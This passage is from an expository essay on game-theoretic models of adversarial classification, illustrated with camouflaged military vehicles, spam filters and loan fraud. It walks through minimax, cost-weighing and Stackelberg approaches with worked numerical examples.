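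Real fielders always choose from a restricted list of classifiers. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, consider neural networks of fixed width and depth, and state that Nash equilibria do not exist in that case. They prove that a best choice still exists for a fielder who moves first. If training scores a network by how far the strongest wrong class outscores the right one, this best choice has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with the same structure. It is also the network that adversarial training aims to find. A secret mixture of several models might still offer a better guarantee than this single network.

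The enemy has less use for randomness than the fielder. Meunier and colleagues show that an enemy who knows the classifier, or the odds in a mixture of classifiers, does just as well by moving each input to one fixed place as by moving it at random. Anyone measuring the worst-case error of a fielded system can therefore ignore random attacks. The enemy needs to randomise only when it must choose its attack before it knows which classifier or mixture the fielder will use.

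A second kind of gap appears when attacking costs the enemy something. In the threshold example, the enemy painted every target. With the threshold at −0.5, painting changed the outcome for only the 6.1% of targets with original scores between −0.5 and 0.5. Another 93.3% were detected despite the paint, and 0.6% would have escaped without it. If paint has any cost, the enemy will paint only the 6.1%. Every object still scoring between −0.5 and 0.5 is then a non-target, so a fielder who noticed could raise the threshold to 0.5 and cut false alarms from 6.7% to 0.6%. The enemy would respond by painting the targets that score between 0.5 and 1.5, and the miss rate would rise to 30.9%.

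*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* proves that the game has no equilibrium when the fielder uses a single classifier, however small the penalty for attacking. The penalty may depend on the share of inputs altered or on the average distance they are moved. The paper also proves that for any single classifier, some mixture of two does better. In its illustration, an attacker can succeed on eight points near the original classifier's boundary. Retraining moves the boundary and leaves seven such points. Under the mixture, attacks always succeed on two of the original eight points and succeed half the time on the other six and on three new ones, for an average of 6.5 successes.

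The payoff in that theorem is the error rate minus the enemy's penalty, so the proof does not show that mixing lowers the guaranteed error rate itself. Mixing cannot lower it in the threshold example, because a fixed threshold of −0.5 still guarantees 6.7% against an enemy who uses paint sparingly, and the argument about pairs rules out anything lower.

The same paper reports a test of a mixture on CIFAR-10. The mixture used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on images that fooled the first, for the remaining 20%. Against an attack adapted to the mixture, accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network alone. Without an attack, it was 80%, compared with 83%. The 55% applies only to the attacks that the researchers tried, and the paper acknowledges that its method has no certified guarantee and that better attacks have always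 turned up. On the minimax view, the experiment therefore shows only that the worst-case error is at least 45%. Showing that it is no higher would require a proof that no permitted alteration does more damage.

### Inspectors and missing nuclear material

Arms-control theorists have also calculated a miss rate as the value of a game. In their survey *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir treat the chance that inspectors miss a diversion of nuclear material this way. Inspectors compare the amount of material a plant should hold with the amount they measure. Measurements are never exact, so material sometimes appears to be missing when none has been taken, and a dishonest operator can hide a theft among the errors.

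In an invented example, inspectors take stock at the end of two periods, and each period's apparent loss has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The operator wants to take 3 kg in total, either all at once or spread over both periods. Because a false accusation is serious, the inspectors allow only a 5% chance of a false alarm over the two periods. They could test each period separately and raise the alarm if either shows a loss above 1.95 kg, or add the two losses and raise the alarm if the total is above 2.33 kg. Both tests have the required false-alarm rate.

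| Chance of missing the theft | All 3 kg in one period | 1.5 kg in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test for each period | 14.4% | 45.6% |
| Test on the total | 31.7% | 31.7% |

If every theft on record had been sudden, the separate tests would have a much lower miss rate on a sample of those thefts than the test on the total. But an operator who knew that the inspectors used the separate tests would take the material in two equal portions. The test on the total misses 31.7% of thefts however the operator divides them, so the inspectors can guarantee that rate.

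The operator can also guarantee this rate, by splitting the theft equally. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test with a given false-alarm rate compares how probable the measurements are with and without the theft. When the split is equal, that comparison depends only on the total, so the inspectors cannot get below 31.7% even if they know the operator's plan. The rate is therefore the value of the game, and neither side has to randomise or keep its choice secret.

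The example works well because the list of moves is complete. Any theft of 3 kg over two periods is some division of 3 kg between them, though an operator who could tamper with the scales would have moves that the list leaves out. Nobody can write a complete list of the ways a crew might disguise a tank.

### The charge of pessimism

Critics of the minimax view say that it prepares the fielder for an enemy who doesn't exist. *Randomization matters* gives the example of self-driving cars, where an attacker without limits could alter every image that a car's camera might receive on any trip. The paper calls this "highly unrealistic". An army that could repaint every vehicle to suit the fielder's latest software would be just as unrealistic.

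Preparing for an attack also raises the error rate when no attack comes. In the threshold example, a fielder who prepares for the paint has an error rate of 3.7% against an enemy who does nothing, when the lowest achievable rate is 2.3%. If the fielder assumes the enemy's strength is 3 when it is zero, the error rate is 15.4%, nearly seven times the lowest achievable rate.

When the enemy can defeat every threshold, the minimax rule no longer helps the fielder choose one. If the enemy could lower target scores by 4, painted targets would look exactly like non-targets, and every threshold would have a worst-case error of 50%. Any sensible fielder would still choose a threshold of 0 over one of −2, because the error rate if the enemy fails to attack is 2.3% at 0 and 25% at −2. The minimax rule ignores this difference because it compares only worst-case errors.

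Defenders of the view can answer the first objection by shortening the list of enemy moves. If the enemy can paint only one vehicle in ten, the fielder should write that limit into S and solve the problem again. The guaranteed error will be lower and will still hold whatever the enemy wants.

Similar-sounding limits on the enemy can lead to very different guarantees. In the threshold example, the enemy could lower each target's score by at most 1. Suppose instead that it may lower scores by 1 on average across the fleet. It can then ignore the vehicles that are hardest to hide and use their share of the reduction on the others. With a threshold of −0.5, the miss rate rises from 6.7% to about 56%. Pydi and Jog prove that, for any classifier, an enemy with a limit on average movement can do at least as much damage as one with the same limit on every input. An army with a common store of netting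 is more like the enemy with the average limit.

The objection that a cautious threshold adds error when the enemy does not attack depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose the enemy paints its vehicles on a fraction q of missions. The average error, in percent, is then 2.3 + 6.8q at a threshold of 0 and 3.7 + 3.0q at the cautious threshold of −0.5. The cautious threshold has the lower error when q is above about 37%, so a fielder who is confident that attacks are rarer than that should reject it. But the enemy chooses q, and it has more reason to paint its vehicles once the fielder returns to a threshold of 0, because painting then adds 6.8 percentage points of error instead of 3.0.

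The objection that worst-case error is too pessimistic is therefore strongest when the enemy has little time, little paint or no idea that a classifier is in use, and weakest when the same opponent will face the same software for years. Even then, a worst-case figure can be too optimistic, because the research described here mostly considers only alterations within a small distance of the original image, partly to represent changes that a person would not notice. These alterations include exact adjustments to single pixels that no crew could make from the ground, but exclude larger changes such as covering the target with a tarpaulin.

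## The view that the enemy weighs the gain from evasion against its cost

One can assume that the enemy alters an input only when the gain exceeds the cost. An enemy that could repaint every vehicle, for example, might decide that most weren't worth repainting. The worst-case view leaves this decision out because it considers only what the enemy can do. Under the cost assumption, a classifier's reliability is the error rate that remains after the enemy has made only the alterations that are worthwhile. Dalvi and colleagues worked this out for spam filters.

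### What each side wants

In the model, the fielder receives a payoff U_C(label, truth) for every input, high for correct labels and negative for mistakes. It also pays for each feature it measures, a feature being any property of the input that the classifier uses, so it may leave out an expensive one. The enemy receives U_A(label, truth) and pays a transformation cost W(x, x′) to change an input x into x′. This cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature, and it is zero if nothing changes. The enemy can alter only its own inputs. If A(x) is what the enemy turns x into, the two sides try to maximise

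- fielder: the average of U_C(label of A(x), truth) − the cost of the features measured
- enemy: the average of U_A(label of A(x), truth) − W(x, A(x)).

The game is not zero-sum, because the fielder gains nothing from what the enemy spends.

Dalvi and colleagues had the two sides take turns. The fielder trains a classifier as if there were no enemy, the enemy finds its best response to that classifier, and the fielder then finds its best response to the enemy. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium only in a special case where each alteration is either impossible or has the same fixed cost. One reason was the number of strategies, since five yes-or-no features allow 32 inputs and more than four billion ways of labelling them, and a spam filter uses far more than five features. They also thought it highly unrealistic to assume that an opponent plays optimally.

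Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's payoffs and costs. They admit that this is unlikely in practice, but think that each side could make a rough guess.

### The cheapest alteration that works

Their classifier is naive Bayes, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. For each feature, it divides the observed value's frequency among targets by its frequency among non-targets and takes the logarithm. It adds up these logarithms and labels the input a target if the total is above a threshold. The difference between the total and the threshold is how much the enemy has to lower the total to evade detection.

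In an invented example, a classifier looks for two signs, a hot engine and a gun barrel. Each sign appears independently in 90% of images of armoured vehicles and 20% of those of lorries (some lorries carry pipes that look like barrels). Each sign present adds ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, to the score, and each missing sign subtracts about 2.1. If vehicles and lorries are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold for reporting a target is zero. An image with both signs scores 3.0 and an image with only one scores −0.6, so the classifier reports a target only when it sees both.

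A crew whose vehicle shows both signs can escape by hiding either one. Suppose that covering the barrel costs 3 units, shielding the engine costs 5, and escaping detection is worth 4. Covering the barrel is then the cheapest alteration that crosses the boundary, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. They write it MCC(x), and the enemy's whole strategy fits in one rule:

A(x) = MCC(x) if the classifier would detect x and W(x, MCC(x)) is less than the gain from escaping; otherwise A(x) = x.

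The crew covers the barrel, because 3 is less than 4. If the barrel cover also cost 5, the crew would do nothing.

With hundreds of features, choosing which ones to change resembles the knapsack problem. Each change has a cost and closes part of the gap, and the enemy wants to close all of it at the lowest total cost. No fast exact method is known for such problems in general, but Dalvi and colleagues found an approximate one that can be made as precise as the user likes.

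In a modern version of the rule, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, assume that the enemy attacks only if the gain minus the cost reaches some minimum margin. They say that after adversarial examples were discovered in image classifiers, researchers largely stopped considering costs and instead limited the distance between the original and altered input. Distance is a poor measure of what fraud costs. For example, switching a payment from an Android phone to an iPhone costs a definite sum of money, regardless of how small the change to the input seems.

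Gains vary too, since a fraudulent payment of $2,000 is worth more than one of $200. Kireev and colleagues found that defences which treat all attacks as equally valuable can make a system less robust against enemies who value some attacks more than others. The same could happen with a classifier that protects equally well against hidden supply trucks and hidden missile launchers.

### How the fielder uses the enemy's rule

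The enemy's rule tells the fielder where each altered input came from. To find how often targets will now produce an image x′, the fielder adds up the probabilities of all the original images that the enemy would turn into x′:

P_A(x′ | target) = the sum of P(x | target) over every x with A(x) = x′.

The probabilities for non-targets don't change. The fielder then relabels each possible image using the new figures. With 1,000 armoured vehicles and 1,000 lorries, the example works out as follows.

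| Signs in the image | Lorries | Vehicles before camouflage | First label | Vehicles after camouflage | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and barrel | 40 | 810 | Target | 0 | Not a target |
| Heat only | 160 | 90 | Not a target | 900 | Target |
| Barrel only | 160 | 90 | Not a target | 90 | Not a target |
| Neither | 640 | 10 | Not a target | 10 | Not a target |

With the first set of labels, the classifier misses 19% of vehicles if nobody uses camouflage and all of them if the crews follow the rule. The new labels reduce misses to 10% but raise false alarms from 4% to 16%. Oddly, the new classifier does not flag any image that shows both a hot engine and a barrel. This is correct if the assumptions hold, because an enemy who follows the rule never leaves both in view, so anything that shows both must be a lorry.

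It also makes the new labels in the example fragile, because they work only if the enemy covers its barrels. If barrel covers cost 5 instead of 3, no crew would use them, and the new classifier would miss 91% of vehicles. Kireev and colleagues say that a defender needs only a lower bound on the enemy's costs, since a system that withstands an enemy with low costs will withstand one with higher costs. That is true of a classifier built to resist every alteration the enemy can afford, but the new labels don't produce such a classifier.

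### The spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, the source of the spam figures given earlier. This collection contains messages from a linguistics mailing list and the spam sent to it. The fielder gained 1 point for each correct label, lost 1 point for each miss, and lost 10 points for each false alarm. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through.

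The spammer could alter a message in one of three ways: adding words at 1 point each, adding words at 0.1 points per letter, or replacing words with synonyms at 1 point each. The payoff of 20 therefore limited the spammer to about 20 words or 200 letters per message.

| Spammer's method | Filter | Misses (of 481) | False alarms (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 94 | 2 |
| Adding words | Original | 481 | 2 |
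| Adding words | Adapted | 93 | 0 |
| Adding words, paid by the letter | Original | 477 | 2 |
| Adding words, paid by the letter | Adapted | 94 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | Original | 408 | 2 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | Adapted | 164 | 1 |

The recovery was almost complete against added words. The original filter had already missed 94 spam messages, which the spammer had no reason to alter. The adapted filter missed 93, so it seems to have caught nearly every message the spammer altered.

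The adapted filter did so well because the experiment gave it the spammer's exact rule, including the true cost of adding a word and the true value of a delivered message, as well as training data from before any tampering. It also benefited because the spammer assumed that the filter's owner was unaware of the attack, and so designed every message to get past the original filter, which was about to be replaced. The spammer added words from a list of those that count as strong evidence of legitimate mail, and stopped as soon as the message would pass as legitimate. A filter with the same list and the same costs can calculate what such messages look like.

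The spammer's attacks even reduced false alarms. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the spammer was unlikely to send spam unaltered, so the adapted filter could pass some legitimate messages that had looked suspicious before. The 40 lorries with hot engines and pipes benefit in the same way.

Synonyms were harder to counter. They raised misses by 314, and the adapted filter recovered only 244 of these. This may be because a synonym removes the original evidence from the message, while added words leave it there.

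The average payoff hides much of this. Based on the counts in the table, the filter's average payoff per message fell from about 0.93 before the attack to 0.66 after the spammer added words, when every spam message was getting through. Legitimate messages kept the average up because they were five times as numerous as spam. In a second collection, where more than half the messages were spam, the original filter's average payoff fell below zero. Similarly, a target classifier could miss every tank and still have a respectable average score if most of the vehicles it sees are lorries.

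Full recovery has a simpler explanation in some current models of *strategic classification*, in which people such as loan applicants pay to improve their scores. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that a classifier can raise its threshold by the largest increase that an applicant could profitably buy. All applicants above the old threshold, and no others, can afford to reach the new one, so the same people pass as before. But this works only because deserving applicants also pay to raise their scores. In the earlier paint example, lorry drivers don't pay to make their vehicles easier to recognise as lorries, so moving the threshold reduced the error only to 6.7%, not to the original 2.3%.

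### Taking turns without end

Dalvi and colleagues counted the 93 misses after the fielder had responded to the spammer but before the spammer responded again. They also let the contest continue. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on that filter's decisions and altered its messages to fool the copy. The fielder then adapted again.

The adapted filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round. But when the spammer could add words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

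The cause was the list of useful words. Suppose "syntax" and "phonology" appear mostly in legitimate messages from linguists, and the spammer adds them to its spam. By the next round of training, the two words are as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so the filter no longer counts them as evidence and the spammer switches to other words. The two words then appear mostly in legitimate messages again, the next filter treats them as evidence of legitimate mail, and the spammer returns to them.

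The vehicle example has the same cycle. Once the classifier treats a hot engine with a visible barrel as a lorry, crews leave their barrels uncovered. The fielder then goes back to the first set of labels, and the crews cover their barrels again.

| After this turn | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fielder trains, no camouflage yet | 19% | 4% |
| Enemy covers barrels | 100% | 4% |
| Fielder adapts | 10% | 16% |
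| Enemy uncovers barrels | 91% | 16% |
| Fielder adapts again | 19% | 4% |

A tester who measured the miss rate only after the fielder's turns would report 10% or 19%, while one who measured it only after the enemy's turns would report 91% or 100%. Over a long campaign, the average miss rate would depend on how long each side took to respond.

Later work found such cycles outside spam filtering too. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a classifier that adds up weighted features. Suppose a feature averages +0.5 for vehicles and −0.5 for lorries, and the enemy can shift it by 1 in either direction. After the enemy's move, vehicles average −0.5 and lorries +0.5, so retraining reverses the sign of the weight. The enemy then shifts the feature the other way. Balcan and colleagues prove that if enough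 features are this easy to alter, alternating between attack and retraining never settles, even though the game has an equilibrium in which the classifier gives such features no weight.

The enemy that Balcan and colleagues study alters inputs even when doing so changes no labels. An enemy who weighs gain against cost would not, and they note that this difference matters. *Randomization matters* proves that a single classifier has no equilibrium against an enemy who attacks only when the attack changes the classifier's answer.

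If no single classifier gives an equilibrium, the fielder may still find one by choosing among several at random. Dritsoula and colleagues object that Dalvi and colleagues let each player adapt only once, and they calculate the Nash equilibrium of a similar game instead. They find that the fielder has to randomise, and should do so over simple rules that each set a threshold on how profitable an attack would be. The probability of using each threshold depends mainly on how much extra reward the enemy could get there.

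The vehicle example has an equilibrium of this kind. The fielder always reports a target when it sees heat and a barrel, and does so a quarter of the time when it sees heat alone. The enemy covers 70 of the 810 barrels. A covered vehicle escapes three times in four, which is worth 3 units on average. This equals the cost of the cover, so the enemy has no reason to change. Neither does the fielder, because equal numbers of vehicles and lorries, 160 of each, now show heat alone. In equilibrium, the classifier misses 22% of vehicles and raises false alarms on 8% of lorries. These rates are worse than after each of the fielder's turns but far better than after the enemy's.

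Retraining faster can backfire on a fielder, according to *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), which models repeated play between loan applicants and lenders. The speed at which lenders adapt doesn't change which stable outcomes are possible, but it does change which one the two sides reach. When lenders adapted five times as fast, the share of starting points that led to their least preferred outcome rose from 30% to 52%.

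### Predicting where the contest ends

In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) try to predict the error rate the classifier would have once both sides stopped adapting. They then use that rate to choose the classifier's features, rather than trying to keep the classifier one step ahead of the enemy.

The motivating example is malicious software that sends spam from other people's computers. A detector flags any computer that sends more than a certain number of e-mails a day. The attacker can send fewer, but each reduction costs the attacker money. The detector's owner can lower the limit, but the detector will eventually flag uninfected computers. At some point neither side gains by going further, and the question is whether the owner can tolerate the number of misses at that point.

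In the model, the enemy moves first. It chooses a transformation T and applies it to all its inputs. The fielder sees the altered data and trains the best classifier against it, h_T. Each altered input that gets through earns the enemy a profit, which shrinks the more the input has changed. If W(T) now stands for the enemy's average profit when the fielder responds with h_T, the enemy chooses

T^e = the transformation with the highest W(T),

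and the predicted end state is T^e together with the classifier trained against it. Calculating W(T) requires training a new classifier for every T, so this is a bilevel optimisation problem, one with a second optimisation inside it. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues use random search to find approximate solutions.

The enemy moves first in this model because the fielder has already chosen the type of classifier and the features before the game begins. The game describes only the later adjustment of the classifier's settings. *Adversarial Data Mining*, a survey by Kantarcioglu and Xi, contrasts this with the model of Brückner and colleagues, in which the fielder moves first. Kantarcioglu and Xi add that a fielder who dislikes the predicted result can raise the cost of alterations, choose other features or switch to another type of classifier.

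In the vehicle example, an enemy who moves first and expects the fielder to retrain will cover 69 barrels. Heat-only images then come from 159 vehicles and 160 lorries, so relabelling them as targets would cause more errors than it removed. The fielder keeps its original labels and misses 25.9% of vehicles.

The prediction depends on the enemy limiting its use of barrel covers. Under the first set of labels, each extra cover would bring the enemy a net gain of 1 unit, and the enemy holds back only because it expects the fielder to notice and retrain. If the fielder needs a year to retrain, or if the crews decide separately whether to use covers, misses could rise far above 25.9% before anything stopped the increase.

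### Choosing features by how they end up

The model is mainly useful for showing which features will last. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compare three features, each of which could be a classifier's only input. For each feature, the innocent class follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The enemy's class has the same spread but a different mean, and the penalty is the profit the enemy loses per unit of change. The curves determine the error rates when the enemy does not adapt.

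| Feature | Enemy's mean | Penalty per unit of change | Error with no enemy response | Predicted error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 16% |
| X2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 10.6% | 13% |
| X3 | 4 | 0 | 6.7% | 23% |

X3 is the best feature on a plain test sample, but it ends up as the worst because the enemy can change it freely. X1 is so hard to change that its error rate hardly changes, but it wasn't very good to begin with. X2 does best in the long run, though it is neither the best on the plain test sample nor the hardest to change.

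Even for X3, the predicted error is far below 50%. The enemy in this simulation could only multiply the feature by a constant, and no constant makes its bell curve match the innocent one. An enemy with more kinds of alteration available could raise the error further.

In a larger simulation with five features, different from the three in the table, the pair X4 and X5 had an error rate of 2.3% before the enemy responded and about 30% afterwards, the highest of the ten possible pairs. X1 and X2 began at 7.7% and had the lowest error afterwards, about 12%. In further simulations with a single feature, the predicted error began to fall noticeably only once the penalty passed a certain level, and raising the penalty beyond a further point had little effect.

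### The lending study

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues applied their method to loan applications they collected in February 2010 from Lending Club, an online lender. The company checked applicants' credit reports but never verified some details, such as home ownership. The "enemy" is an applicant who won't repay the loan and improves the application to get it.

After cleaning, the data contained 5,850 applications with 15 features, including income, credit score and existing debts. A naive Bayes classifier separated good loans from bad ones with 89.95% accuracy. The researchers then calculated how bad applicants would change their details if each accepted loan earned them $8,978.80, the average amount requested, and retrained the classifier on the altered data.

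When every change was free, accuracy fell to about 61% (the paper gives both 61.52% and 61.25%). When five of the features, including the credit score, cost $500 per step to improve, accuracy was 72.28%. Costs of $300, $400 and $600 gave similar results. With only the better half of the features, the classifier still reached 70.92%.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues conclude that the lender need not prepare for the worst case, which might force it to raise interest rates for everyone and lose good customers. The difference between 61% and 72% is the best numerical argument in their paper for taking costs into account. But the applicants' responses come from the model rather than from observation, and the $500 is also an assumption.

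The starting accuracy is also partly artificial. To get enough bad loans, the researchers took applications that the company had removed, often for unclear reasons, and made them look worse by cutting monthly income to a third, tripling the debt-to-income ratio and lowering the credit score by three ranges. These applications would be easy for a classifier to recognise. The method also optimised each feature separately and counted the full profit from the loan each time, so an applicant could in principle spend more on all the changes together than the loan was worth.

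### From spam and loans to camouflage

Dalvi and colleagues tested only e-mail. The survey by Kantarcioglu and Xi, though funded by the US Army Research Office, mainly uses examples of spam and attacks on computers. None of the experiments involved hiding a vehicle, so the error rates don't show how reliable a target classifier would be against an enemy trying to evade it.

The decision rule carries over most easily. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product. A tank crew has a similar limit, because netting that stops the turret from turning defeats the purpose of having a tank there. The warning about features also carries over. A feature that separates vehicles from lorries very well in today's images may be a poor choice if a crew can hide it with a cheap sheet.

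The near-complete recovery from 481 misses to 93 is harder to transfer. Many kinds of camouflage cover something up, which is more like replacing words with synonyms than adding words, and the adapted filter still missed 164 messages when synonyms were used. The fielder would also need to know the enemy's costs. Dalvi and colleagues set the cost of a word themselves, but the fielder would have to measure or guess the cost of a heat shield.

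A spammer also has finer control over what the classifier receives, because it can edit each message separately and the classifier receives exactly the words the spammer typed. A crew chooses one disguise for a vehicle that sensors may see from many angles and in different weather. The lowest-cost alteration for one image may be useless in the next, so W(x, x′) would have to describe the cost of a disguise across all the images it affects.

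An e-mail provider can also learn about missed spam from its users' complaints, whereas a fielder may never find out which vehicles its classifier missed, and so may not notice that the enemy has changed its methods.

Whether camouflage would produce the same endless cycle depends on how easily crews can undo it. A spammer can drop a word from tomorrow's messages without spending anything. Reusable barrel covers are similar because, once bought, they would make each later switch cheaper than in the model. A permanent change to the vehicle would stop the cycle in the example at the fielder's first adaptation, with 10% misses and 16% false alarms. An enemy who foresaw this would have good reason not to make the change.

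## The view that the fielder should commit to a model with the enemy's reply in mind

A fielder who can retrain its classifier every week can respond after the enemy adapts, but one who needs a year to approve new software has to keep using the same classifier for that year. The slower fielder could work out in advance how the enemy would respond to each classifier it might use, and choose the one with the lowest error rate after the response. On this view, that error rate is the classifier's reliability.

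The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the fielder moves first and the enemy weighs its gain against its costs. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had the enemy move first. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) object in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that the fielder then knows how the inputs will change before choosing a model, and so faces an ordinary training problem.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats Stackelberg games as a special case of performative prediction, in which the enemy's best response to a classifier h determines the distribution D(h). Testers would need this response rule to correct a plain sample.

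### The two models with costs added

Suppose that, in the two-model example, shielding heat costs the enemy the equivalent of 20 percentage points of misses, and disguising shape costs it 30. The table shows the miss rates, with the enemy's payoff after costs in brackets.

| | Enemy does nothing | Enemy shields heat | Enemy disguises shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (heat) | 5% (5) | 40% (20) | 10% (−20) |
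| Model B (shape) | 8% (8) | 12% (−8) | 35% (5) |

The enemy would respond to model A by shielding heat, and A would then miss 40% of vehicles. Neither countermeasure is worthwhile against model B, so the enemy would do nothing and B would miss 8%. The fielder therefore commits to B.

A plain test sample also gives B a miss rate of 8%, but would lead the fielder to choose A. A worst-case analysis would lead the fielder to choose B, but it puts B's miss rate at 35% because it ignores the drawbacks of disguise for the enemy.

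B's 8% miss rate holds only if the estimated 30-point cost of disguise is roughly right. Disguise raises B's misses by 27 points, so the enemy leaves its vehicles plain only if disguise costs more than that. B's miss rate is 8% at a cost of 28 points but 35% at 26. An error of a few points in the estimated cost can therefore more than quadruple the miss rate, and the fielder would see no gradual rise beforehand.

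In that case B would still be the right choice, since A misses 40%. Misjudging the cost of heat shielding could lead the fielder to choose the wrong model. A fielder who thinks shielding costs the enemy 36 points will expect no countermeasures against A and choose it for its 5% miss rate. If the true cost is 34, the enemy will shield its vehicles and A will miss 40%, whereas B would have missed 8%.

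### When the enemy has two equally good replies

If the penalty for disguise is exactly 27 points, the enemy gets 8 points against B whether or not it disguises its vehicles, so its payoffs don't determine which it will do. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) describes two standard conventions for such ties. Under the strong, or optimistic, convention, the follower picks the reply that is best for the leader, so B misses 8%. Under the weak, or pessimistic, convention, it picks the reply that is worst for the leader, so B misses 35%. Brückner and Scheffer use the pessimistic convention.

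Exact ties matter because a fielder who optimises carefully tends to create them. Suppose the fielder announces that it will use A with probability p and B otherwise, and keeps the result of the draw secret. The enemy's payoffs after costs are then as follows.

- Enemy does nothing: 8 − 3p
- Enemy shields heat: 12 + 28p − 20 = 28p − 8
- Enemy disguises shape: 35 − 25p − 30 = 5 − 25p

As long as the enemy does nothing, using A more often lowers the miss rate. The enemy is indifferent between doing nothing and shielding heat when 28p − 8 = 8 − 3p, which gives p = 16/31, or about 52%. At that value, the miss rate is 6.5% if the enemy does nothing and 26.5% if it shields heat.

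An optimistic fielder would choose exactly those odds and expect 6.5%. A pessimistic fielder would keep p slightly lower and could get arbitrarily close to 6.5% without reaching it. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) points out that linear programming, a fast standard technique, can find the optimistic solution in games with finitely many moves.

If the fielder knows the costs exactly, the choice of convention makes almost no difference here, because the fielder can give up a tiny amount of performance to make the enemy strictly prefer to do nothing. If the cost estimates are uncertain, that amount has to be larger than the likely error in them.

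### A game for classifiers with adjustable weights

A table works for a game with two models and three enemy moves, but most classifiers have thousands of parameters, and their designers often assume an enemy can alter the inputs by degrees. Brückner and Scheffer define the *Stackelberg prediction game* for this situation.

Their classifier gives each input x a score w · x, which means that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It reports a target if the score is above zero. Let x′ᵢ be the altered version of training input xᵢ, whose true class is yᵢ. If all inputs count equally, the two sides try to minimise

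- fielder's cost: the average of L_F(w · x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ½ρ_F‖w‖²
- enemy's cost: the average of L_E(w · x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ½ρ_E × the average of ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The loss functions L_F and L_E measure how bad a given score is for the fielder and the enemy, respectively. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and penalising it stops the classifier from relying too heavily on quirks of the training data. The last term, the transformation cost, grows with the square of the distance an input is moved, so doubling the distance quadruples it. ρ_E sets how heavily alterations are penalised.

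Write X′ for the whole altered sample and R(w) for the set of altered samples that minimise the enemy's cost when the weights are w. The fielder solves

min over w of [ max over X′ in R(w) of the fielder's cost ].

This is a bilevel problem like that of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, but with the enemy's optimisation inside the fielder's. The "max" is the pessimistic rule for ties, which assumes that the enemy picks whichever of its equally good moves is worst for the fielder. The problem resembles the worst-case problem, except that the enemy may choose only among the moves that are best for itself, rather than any permitted move.

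### How the theorem removes a level

Brückner and Scheffer note that even the simplest bilevel problems, those with only linear functions, are NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their Theorem 1 identifies a class of games in which the enemy's problem is very easy to solve.

Take one input. The enemy wants the x′ that minimises L_E(w · x′, y) + ½ρ_E‖x′ − x‖². At the minimum a small further change makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

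L_E′ w + ρ_E(x′ − x) = 0, so x′ = x + τw, where τ = −L_E′/ρ_E.

Here L_E′ is the rate at which the enemy's loss rises with the score, measured at the altered input. The equation shows that the enemy always moves an input along the direction of the weights, because that changes the score most for the distance travelled. Only the distance, set by τ, remains unknown. The new score is w · x + τ‖w‖², so τ has to satisfy

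τ = −L_E′(w · x + τ‖w‖², y) / ρ_E.

The fielder can now replace the enemy's problem with one such equation for each input. This leaves a single-level problem, in which the fielder minimises its own objective over the weights and the τ's together.

Suppose, for example, that the weights are 2 for heat and 1 for shape, ρ_E is 5, and the enemy's loss is the score, so that L_E′ = 1. Then τ = −1/5, and the enemy lowers heat by 0.4 and the shape measurement by 0.2. A vehicle that scored 2 now scores 1, and the classifier still detects it.

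If the fielder doubles both weights, every unaltered image keeps its label, because each score doubles without changing sign. But the enemy now lowers heat by 0.8 and shape by 0.4, so the vehicle's score falls from 4 to 0 and the classifier no longer reports the vehicle. A fielder who anticipates this reply has a reason to keep the weights small, but a test on unaltered images cannot reveal that reason.

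The theorem needs two conditions. First, the enemy's loss must be smooth and convex (its graph never bends downwards), so that adding the quadratic cost gives the enemy exactly one best reply. Second, the feature space must be unrestricted, so that a real input exists for every combination of feature values the enemy might want.

Under these conditions the rule for ties has no effect. Several real inputs may share the best feature values, but the classifier gives them all the same score, so the fielder doesn't care which one the enemy uses.

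The quadratic cost also prevents sudden changes of reply like the one in the two-model example. Very small alterations cost almost nothing, so this enemy nearly always makes some, and they become slightly larger as ρ_E falls. An enemy who must either buy a heat shield or go without cannot adjust gradually in this way.

### Three versions of the enemy

Brückner and Scheffer study three enemy loss functions. In the worst-case version, the enemy's loss is the negative of the fielder's. The theorem doesn't apply to this version, because a loss and its negative cannot both be convex unless the loss is a straight line. They instead limit how far each input may move and minimise the worst loss within that limit.

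In the linear version, the enemy's loss is the score itself, as in the example above, and all scores fall by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ_E. If the fielder uses the loss function of a *support vector machine*, a standard method that looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, the game becomes a known variant of that method with uneven margins. In the ordinary method, targets should score at least 1 and non-targets at most −1. If κ is 1, unaltered targets should score at least 2 and unaltered non-targets at most 0. As the penalty on alterations grows very large, κ shrinks to zero and the variant reduces to the ordinary method.

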